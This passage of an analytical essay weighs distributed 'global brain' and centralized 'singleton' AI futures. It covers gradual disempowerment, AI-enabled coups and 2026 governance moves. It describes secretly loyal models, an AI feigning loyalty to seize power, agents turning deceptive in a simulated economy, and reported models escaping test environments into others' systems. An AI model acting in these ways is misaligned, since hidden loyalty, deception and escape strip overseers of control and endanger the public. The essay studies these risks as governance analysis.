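A short lead can still matter, especially now that AI speeds up AI research. If open models trail by a year, their users will have today's best abilities next year, but by then the leader may have used those abilities to build something better or to keep others out. The spread of abilities makes monopoly less likely, but it also gives more small groups the means to attack. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* points out that better hacking tools reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure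 at a critical moment.

### Losing control without a takeover

A global brain could also stop serving people without anyone seizing it. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they need people to take part. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, but it loses that reason once machines do the work better.

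Competition then pushes people to hand decisions to AI. A manager who insists on human decisions may lose business to a rival who lets AI decide, and governments and the people who produce news and entertainment face the same pressure. Each part of society also influences the others. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that gain from automation can lobby it too.

Suppose cautious owners hold 90 percent of the world's capital and earn 5 percent a year, while owners who hand every decision to AI hold 10 percent and earn 8 percent. If both groups reinvest everything, the cautious owners' share falls below half after about 78 years. If AI raised these returns to 50 and 80 percent, it would take only about 12 years, so a "gradual" shift could happen in less than a generation.

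Tom Davidson gave the best reply, in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agreed that people would stop earning wages but argued that they would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. Governments could tax whatever AIs earned. AI might produce most films and books, but people would still choose which to pay for.

Davidson also doubted that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would all lose power if their AIs were honest and did as they were told. He argued that the AIs would warn them, that the group would be small enough to coordinate, and that its members would have reason to keep agreements because they would deal with one another repeatedly. He guessed that a world where everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among people, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned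 AI. He added that people could respond to a slow problem as it emerged.

This reply gives a reason to think it less likely that everyone will lose power, but it doesn't support the idea of a global brain, because Davidson expected a small elite to keep the power that others lost. He also described how his reply could fail. Coordination would be harder with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. People might come to prefer AIs that flattered them and played down the danger, while those who insisted on honest ones became a shrinking minority.

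Another doubt is whether owning wealth would give people control over it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in tax rates or government spending. AI might similarly manage people's wealth in their name, leaving them with little say over it. However, English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, so the example hardly shows that rulers fail to notice when they are losing power.

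Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes matters worse. Their scenario leaves out strikes, political movements and other resistance, which could slow or reverse the process. Resistance might begin before AI had done much harm, because people act on what they expect, just as a sound bank can fail if enough depositors expect it to.

Resistance is the negative feedback that a self-regulating society needs, but it could damage the global brain as well as protect it. For example, a country that feared foreign AI might disconnect its networks from everyone else's. Resistance also has to happen early enough, because workers have little leverage if they strike after machines have replaced them.

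### How a few people could seize control

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals with a more sudden danger, that a small group or even one person could use AI to take over a country. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. If a coup needs 20 officers and each independently has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that they all obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If copies of one AI model fill all 20 posts, they will probably make the same choice, and the chance that they all obey could be close to 90 percent.

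A head of state might openly demand that military AI put the leader's orders first. Someone inside an AI company could instead build in a secret loyalty. For example, a chief executive could order AI engineers to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could then make its successors secretly loyal too. Years later, one of those successors might control military robots. Forethought also warns that a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into an army's systems.

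According to Forethought, the risk is much higher if one AI project is far ahead, but it remains serious even if several companies are at a similar level. Competition may keep any one company from dominating the market, but a president could still misuse the AI that the army has bought.

A coup in one country would not by itself create a singleton, because other states could still resist. It could lead to one if that country's AI gave it overwhelming power over the rest. The new ruler could then replace even the people who had helped with the coup, and might stay in power indefinitely.

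### What could make a singleton permanent

Bostrom thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. He also thought cryptography could make highly centralized singletons harder to form. It might also weaken an existing one by letting conspirators talk privately. But a singleton could ban private encryption everywhere, or watch what people typed before they encrypted it.

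*What is lock-in?* quotes a definition from the physicist Jess Riedel that combines lasting power with lasting goals. On this definition, an AI singleton locks in its values if they do not change over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argued in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that such lock-in is technically feasible once AI can do everything people can do, at least as cheaply. They began with why past governments failed to last.

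| Source of change | Example | Why it might not affect a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | It would have no foreign rival |
| Aging and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems need not age or die |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | It could be too dominant for others to exploit an invention |
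| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or fail to stop one | Loyal AI could replace soldiers |

Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis which found that ending aging would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Removing a ruler's need for human supporters may therefore do more to make a regime last than ending aging would.

The singleton would also have to preserve its goals, which digital copies make easier. If each of three copies independently has a 1 percent chance of error, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 times. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000. The singleton could keep copies in different places so that no local disaster would destroy them all.

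It is easier to make an AI remember a goal than to keep it wanting that goal, because an AI that learns from experience may come to care about different things, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggested often resetting AIs to a thoroughly tested state, or asking a fresh copy with the original values to judge any difficult new case. AIs with slightly different experiences could also vote, which corrects random changes but doesn't help if they all find the same new argument convincing, just as identical models can share a blind spot.

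A very cautious institution could prevent its AIs from meeting such arguments by stopping philosophy and even technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues were most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilization could achieve it by stagnating completely. They thought stability for trillions of years was also more likely than not to be possible, unless alien civilizations intervened. They were less sure about keeping AI aligned than about storing information or resisting attacks. They also distinguished what people could build from what people would choose to build.

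Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he named this kind of lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, but nobody can test whether a society could stay stable for millions of years.

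A new singleton would also have to survive its first decades, while it still depended on technology that people did not fully understand. A commenter on LessWrong's post of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a coup leader would have to trust the AI, because few people would be left to keep it in check. If the AI had only pretended to be loyal, it could take power for itself, and the world might still have a singleton, but one controlled by the AI instead of the leader.

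Factions are another danger. Suppose three ministers run the army, the police and the computers, each with AI that obeys only that minister. Any two could combine against the third, so the arrangement is no more secure than an ordinary junta. Giving all the AI one master would remove the factions, but then a single flaw or hidden loyalty could affect all of it. But factions could also protect everyone else by preventing any one minister from gaining total power.

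Stability isn't always bad. Finnveden and colleagues pointed out that an institution could resist all changes except those made in ways its founders approved, such as through votes or moral reflection. A singleton like that could permanently protect elections and still let people change almost any policy. But its founders would have to get those protections right before they made the institution hard to overthrow.

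### Which mistakes people could undo

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a setback from a permanent loss. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over important decisions and have no realistic means of regaining it. This could happen even if they were numerous and prosperous.

Bostrom listed several ways in which neighboring countries limit the damage when a country is badly run. They may overtake the failing country or intervene in it, its people may leave, and foreign inventions may reach it. Successful societies may also inspire its people to demand reform. None of this would help against a bad singleton, which would have no neighbors. Stagnation would not put it at risk either, so the extreme caution that preserved its values could also preserve its mistakes.

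A global brain would keep these corrections as long as its parts remained independent enough to try different things. A singleton would be better at preventing irreversible mistakes.

| Mistake | In a global brain | Under a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| One region adopts a ruinous policy | Other regions can offer help, refuge or a better example | The agency can end the policy, if it recognizes the mistake |
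| A laboratory releases self-copying machines | Nobody may be able to stop them afterward | The agency has a better chance of preventing the release |
| AI gradually displaces people from decisions | People can resist, but may struggle to act together | The agency can reverse course, if people still control it |
| Whoever is most powerful abuses that power | Others can resist while they remain independent | People need rules that still bind the agency, or a successful revolt |

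The two arrangements also differ in how easily one could turn into the other. A global brain could become a singleton through a monopoly, a coup or a deliberate agreement. A singleton could give up its power, but it would be able to stop anyone from taking it.

Over a long enough time, this difference could decide which arrangement lasts. Finnveden and colleagues noted that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If a global brain had a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent singleton, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting one century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five centuries.

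The yearly chance that a global brain becomes a singleton could fall over time. If it started at 1 percent and halved every century because people kept getting better at preventing coups and monopolies, the global brain would have about a 13 percent chance of never becoming a singleton.

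## What each picture implies for governing AI

Whether a global brain turns into a singleton depends partly on how people govern AI. People could use either picture to recommend policies or to predict which policies will win out, and the policies they predict may not be the ones they recommend. Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form but did not make one a goal in itself, so someone could accept his forecast and still work to delay a singleton. Heylighen both expected and welcomed a global brain, which makes it harder to tell his forecasts from his hopes.

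### A closed project or open code

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how the world's nations might build a safe superintelligence together. Goertzel quotes him as saying the project would have to be an "extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise". It might have to physically isolate its scientists and allow them one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. All of humanity could have a say in the project's aims, perhaps through the United Nations General Assembly, while a single scientist did the work.

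Bostrom thought that learning to control a superintelligence might depend more on exceptional ability than on trial and error, which favors a small team. Secrecy also protects a lead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argued that openness could make the competition closer and leave the leader less time for safety. A team two years ahead can spend a year on testing and still finish first, unless rivals can copy its work within weeks.

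He admitted that the necessary security might be almost unattainable at the time, though better surveillance and lie detection could make it feasible later in the century. A successful project could also found a singleton, and Bostrom had warned in 2005 that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization, because the whole civilization would depend on it. He thought that creating one by force would be dangerous while other powers could fight back, but that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

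Goertzel called this outlook "vanguardism" and said that Bostrom came close to recommending it. But in the passage Goertzel quotes, Bostrom describes what a safe joint project would require and does not quite call for starting one. Goertzel also quoted Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer on technology, who expected that whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few.

Goertzel preferred open-source development, in which anyone can read, use and change the code, and was building his own AI system, OpenCog, this way. He argued that such a project could draw on the technical and moral insight of the whole world. It would also make it more likely that many AIs would appear in different places and have to coordinate with one another. He conceded that someone could copy the code in private and use it to build killer robots or an evil superintelligence. He thought many AIs would prevent disasters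 better than a single project would, but wrote that this was a guess and open to debate.

Goertzel also doubted that governments could regulate AI at all. Governments struggle to control even nuclear weapons, which need special materials and expensive machinery. But training a leading AI model now takes huge data centers full of specialized chips, which inspectors can find and count. Goertzel's doubt applies better to what happens after training, because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can run it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints.

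Caution about openness has an advantage because a closed project can publish its work later, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. But a closed project might use the delay to make itself impossible to challenge, which would be just as hard to undo.

Goertzel correctly expected companies such as Google, rather than a small group under the United Nations, to drive progress. But he was open to some central control. He proposed an AI Nanny, which he granted would in a sense be a police state, though he hoped it would be a compassionate one. He thought something like it might emerge partly by accident, as people across the internet used AI to watch one another for their own reasons.

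### The argument from a vulnerable world

Bostrom made his strongest case for global enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or gray (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributed to luck. Atomic bombs, for example, turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Nobody knew in advance that physics would not allow people to build a bomb at home from common materials.

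He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that at least a few would use a weapon of mass destruction even if doing so would badly harm them.

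A few people may be enough, so the argument doesn't depend on a low opinion of people in general. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon and nobody could stop them. If 1,000 people have access to it, the chance that at least one uses it is about 0.1 percent. With a million people, the chance is 63 percent, and with 10 million it is over 99.99 percent.

Bostrom distinguished dangers that call for different remedies. A cheap weapon that individuals can make calls for preventive policing, which each country could in principle carry out at home. Policing citizens doesn't help if a technology rewards whichever state strikes first, or if every state gains from adding a little to a shared disaster. Those dangers call for effective global governance, and so does the cheap weapon if one country refuses to police it, as in the assembler case.

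As an example of extreme policing, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI screening the recordings and officers reviewing anything suspicious. He did not propose building this now, and he acknowledged that such powers could help a despot take or keep control.

Some critics object mainly to the remedy. Four years earlier, Goertzel had written that stopping all dangerous technologies would require a global police state, which would be very difficult to create, ethically questionable and probably ineffective. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized the school of thought Bostrom belongs to for advocating dangerous ways of reducing risk.

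Arithmetic supports the doubt about effectiveness. Suppose a system watches 8 billion people, catches 99 percent of those planning a catastrophe and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. If there are 100 plotters, it will catch 99 of them and flag about 8 million innocent people. With a true black ball, the one plotter it misses may be enough to cause the catastrophe.

David Manheim argued in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that a complex and tightly connected civilization could collapse without any single terrible invention. An agency that looked only for such inventions might miss this danger, and might add to it if everything came to depend on the agency.

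These objections weaken the case for watching everyone more than the case for enforcing a few rules everywhere. As long as dangerous AI requires an enormous data center, inspectors can watch the data centers and leave other people alone. That would be harder if equally dangerous models could run on ordinary computers. Anyone who thinks that likely has a reason to want a singleton, or at least worldwide enforcement, before it happens. But this would risk tyranny, which has happened many times, to guard against a technology that would destroy civilization by default, and nobody knows whether such a technology is possible.

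### Safeguards between AI agents

Someone who expects a global brain would put safeguards on the connections between its parts. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for patchwork AGI, in which general ability arises from many agents working together. They would have the agents trade services in a controlled market, separated from the open internet, with monitored gates to the outside world. They think this might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe and regulate dealings between agents more easily than one system's internal reasoning.

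Every agent in this market would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-risk task, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent could gain 100 by cheating and would keep that gain even if caught. If overseers catch one cheat in four, the bond must exceed 400 to make cheating unprofitable. No bond would be large enough to deter an agent that expected to gain control of the whole market.

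The market would also charge agents for the harm they do to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near copies of existing entries would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop surges in activity, as they do on stock exchanges in a crash. Other controls would cap an agent's computing power if its abilities jumped.

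This market is the first of four layers of defense. The second is a set of minimum standards for each agent, including a reliable way for authorized people to stop it and any work it has passed to other agents. In the third, overseers would watch for groups of agents that gain resources and solve problems no member could solve alone. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the thresholds secret so that agents could not stay just below them. The fourth is external regulation, in which courts could hold a group of agents liable as they now do a company, and insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them.

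If each layer independently fails to stop 10 percent of disasters, only 1 in 10,000 gets past all four. But if in 5 percent of cases a common flaw disables all the layers at once, the overall failure rate is about 5 percent. The flaw could be that one widely used model serves as trader, judge and monitor. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that their approach works only if the layers fail for largely different reasons.

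They also accept that somebody must run the central parts, such as the register of identities. Too much centralization would make it easier for powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, to seize control and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Their proposal would limit this risk by preventing any agent or owner from gaining too much power. It also includes international standards that leave no safe haven for dangerous agents. Such a market might solve Schneider's problem that no one has authority over interacting services from rival companies, but only if the rivals had to join it.

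In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes dividing authority over AI agents the way constitutions divide authority over people. Today, one agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan would have one branch set the task's limits in software-enforced contracts, a second do the work in a sealed computing environment, and a third check the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step.

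Ruan cites evidence that agents need some outside check. In one simulated economy, 31.4 percent of the agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception, and they gained wealth much faster than honest agents. In a security test, mixed attacks on AI agents succeeded 84 percent of the time on average. These results show a serious problem, but they don't show whether Ruan's solution would work. He illustrates that solution with a design for settling payments across borders. Ruan works for the foundation behind NetX, the platform he proposes, which has its own digital token, so he has a stake in the answer.

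A separation of powers also needs someone to settle disputes between the branches. Ruan gives this task to a "Judicial DAO", a court run through a decentralized organization whose rules are written into software. He concedes that more work is needed to explain why everyone should accept its rulings. If those rulings were binding everywhere and no one could overrule the court, it would be very close to a singleton.

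### Many authorities or one

The political economist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying arrangements between a single ruler and no ruler. In one such arrangement, a polycentric system, many partly independent centers of authority make and enforce rules at different levels. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities. They found that small and medium-sized departments generally served similar neighborhoods at least as well as large ones, though some specialized services, such as crime laboratories, worked better on a larger scale.

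In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. The successful ones usually had monitors who answered to the users, penalties that started small and rose for repeat offenders, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Communities built larger systems out of smaller ones. The AI agents that drained their shared battery had none of these institutions, so their failure is not evidence against her findings.

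Ostrom's approach, applied to AI, would let companies, insurers, cities and national regulators each enforce some rules and learn from one another. This resembles the mix of central and distributed control that Heylighen defended, but it doesn't match his definition of a global brain, which has no controller. Ostrom later recommended a polycentric approach to climate change and listed its problems, including inconsistent policies, free riding and "leakage", in which a polluting activity moves somewhere with weaker rules. An AI company could likewise move its training to a more lenient country.

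Suppose that 20 regions each have a regulator with a 5 percent chance of missing a dangerous system, and that the regulators fail independently. On average, one region will suffer a failure. A single world regulator with the same 5 percent chance would also cause an average of one regional failure, but any failure would affect all 20 regions at once. Separate regulators are safer if the damage stays local, because the unaffected regions can usually help the others. If one failure anywhere harms the whole world, the chance of disaster is 64 percent with separate regulators and 5 percent with a single one.

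Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed similar trade-offs in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of international bodies for trade, the environment and security. They found that a central institution can have more political weight, prevent conflicting rules and spare poorer countries the expense of attending many separate meetings. But it can be slow to create and hard to change, and if it fails, there may be nothing to replace it. Negotiators must also choose between strict rules that few countries will accept and weak ones that many will. When there are several institutions, countries can bring an issue to whichever suits them best.

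Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could be valuable if it covered a coherent set of issues, but locking in a poorly designed one could be worse than having many separate bodies. They expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organized themselves or were inadequate.

AI governance has stayed fragmented. The European Union passed an AI law in 2024, the Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature later that year, and the United Nations created a scientific panel in 2025. Governments have also held a series of summits, most recently in New Delhi in February 2026. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will evaluate models before release under agreements with the companies, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in May. None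 of these efforts can stop a dangerous system everywhere.

### What each picture predicts

If one of the two worlds is forming, it should eventually leave visible signs in the way people govern AI.

| What to observe | As a global brain forms | As a singleton forms |
|---|---|---|
| Who can veto a dangerous system | No single party, though suppliers and customers can refuse to deal with it | One agency, anywhere in the world |
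| How rules spread | Others adopt them because they are useful | The agency enforces them on anyone who refuses |
| What regulators examine | Interactions among many systems | The strongest models and anyone who could rival the agency |
| Who gains power | Governments and firms both lose it | One government, firm or AI gains it over all the others |

The row on what regulators examine is the least reliable, because a singleton might also want to monitor interactions. Some events would fit both columns. Heylighen and Bostrom both expected closer ties between countries, a growing role for international bodies, and more demand for rules after accidents. Heylighen thought instability would create pressure for new kinds of regulation, and Bostrom noted that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. New AI rules after an accident would therefore be weak evidence for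 one picture over the other.

A better way to tell which picture applies is to see what happens when a powerful party refuses to comply. Under a singleton, the agency in charge would make it comply. In a mature global brain, the party would depend too much on others to hold out for long. If the party keeps refusing and prospers, the world is still multipolar.

### Who could stop a model in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the American government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions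 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, regards the result as a de facto licensing system.

The government may have gone further in July. Two people told CNBC that it had begun deciding which companies could use new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. But a White House official said the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints the CNBC story. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the reported change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

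A government that can order a leading company to withdraw a product has something like the veto in the table's singleton column, but here that veto reaches only as far as American power does. The Commerce Department could not have ordered a Chinese laboratory to withdraw a model or recalled weights that people had already downloaded. So far, this is the kind of power a strong state has in a multipolar world. It would point to a singleton if other major powers could no longer release models without Washington's consent.

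The government's use of this power fits neither picture well. The government has not published the framework, and Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favors the big companies that have read the rules over open-source developers, most of whom have not. In a global brain, such information must circulate so the parts can respond to it. A singleton can keep secrets, but it can't coordinate people through rules they have never seen. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, adds that the June order relies on broad presidential discretion and bypasses the usual rulemaking process. The order therefore lacks the checks that would make a powerful agency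 safer.

### Promises, laws and limits

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Each company is supposed to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the rest, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord created no legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of laws later.

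The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold the board reviews by then. But a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

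The accord looks like rules spreading by adoption. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Yet the companies signed at the White House, three months after the government had taken two models off the market. They may have volunteered to avoid being compelled, so it's hard to tell adoption from enforcement here.

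The accord followed a series of failures that both pictures would lead us to expect. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments and entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* confirms that one purpose of the new controls is to keep models from doing this. But auditors will look at one company at a time, and the accord assigns nobody to examine how agents from different companies interact, which Schneider and Tomašev and colleagues consider the most neglected problem.

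*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress in AI so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

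This would replace part of the president's discretion with law, but the veto would still be national. If each generation of models takes 180 days to build, a 90-day wait stretches the cycle to 270 days. In 540 days, a foreign rival that does not wait could build three generations while an American company builds two. The policy therefore needs either a large lead or an agreement with the rival, and a government that wanted to keep the policy would have a reason to press other countries to adopt it.

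Commentators also disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the dangers, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably to the September essay, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

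On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

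The limits are the proposal closest to Ostrom's self-governing communities, because the users of a dangerous technology would set their own rules. But her communities depended on penalties and on monitors they could trust. If laboratories cannot agree on how to measure ability, none can be sure that another has stayed within the limit. An agreement that everyone trusted and obeyed without a central enforcer would be good evidence for a global brain. If it held only because governments punished violators, it would be evidence of a multipolar world or, if one government could punish every violator, of a singleton.

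Britain's planned Manchester Compact would work at the level of states. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek agreement that people must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the prime minister's office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of dangers and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

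A shared set of principles fits both pictures, since each involves closer international ties. If countries adopted the principles because they made cooperation easier, that would support Heylighen's self-organizing global brain. Later giving an international body the power to inspect laboratories and shut them down would support Bostrom's singleton. Britain has not yet secured either kind of agreement.

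### Heylighen's deadline

Most of the developments that Heylighen forecast in 2007 are due by 2027. Several concern the rules for AI or the power of those who make them.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software will choose actions and carry them out | Correct |
| Computer networks will develop an immune system | Partly correct, but companies and states run much of it |
| Global institutions will become more important | Largely wrong for AI, where national governments have the strongest powers |
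| Universal rules will constrain people less than national laws | Untested, because there are no universal AI rules |
| Governments and corporations will lose power over society | Wrong so far for AI |

Heylighen compared the immune system to white blood cells, which recognize intruders without instructions from the brain. In the United States, the June order instead told the Treasury and two security agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws (CGTN, 2026). The clearinghouse spreads information much as a global brain would, but officials set it up and help run it.

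Heylighen's most important mistake was about power. He thought the web could choose and act intelligently without sophisticated AI programs, through better links and rankings that learned from everyone who used them. If that had been enough, no company would have owned the resulting intelligence. But the software that now acts for people depends mostly on large models, and whoever owns a model can change it, charge for it or withdraw it. A government that can give orders to the owner has some of the same power.

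Heylighen foresaw that size would sometimes give firms an advantage and even create global monopolies. He also expected the most powerful countries to resist global institutions because they had the most power to lose. The American government's preference for its own framework is consistent with that, but a theory that treats states as rivals would predict the same thing.

He wrote that one failed forecast should not count against his whole model, but that several would be reason enough to look for a better one. He allowed about 50 years for the superorganism to become obvious to everyone, so his failed forecasts about power and global institutions are not yet decisive. But power has moved in the opposite direction from the one he expected while AI has become more capable.
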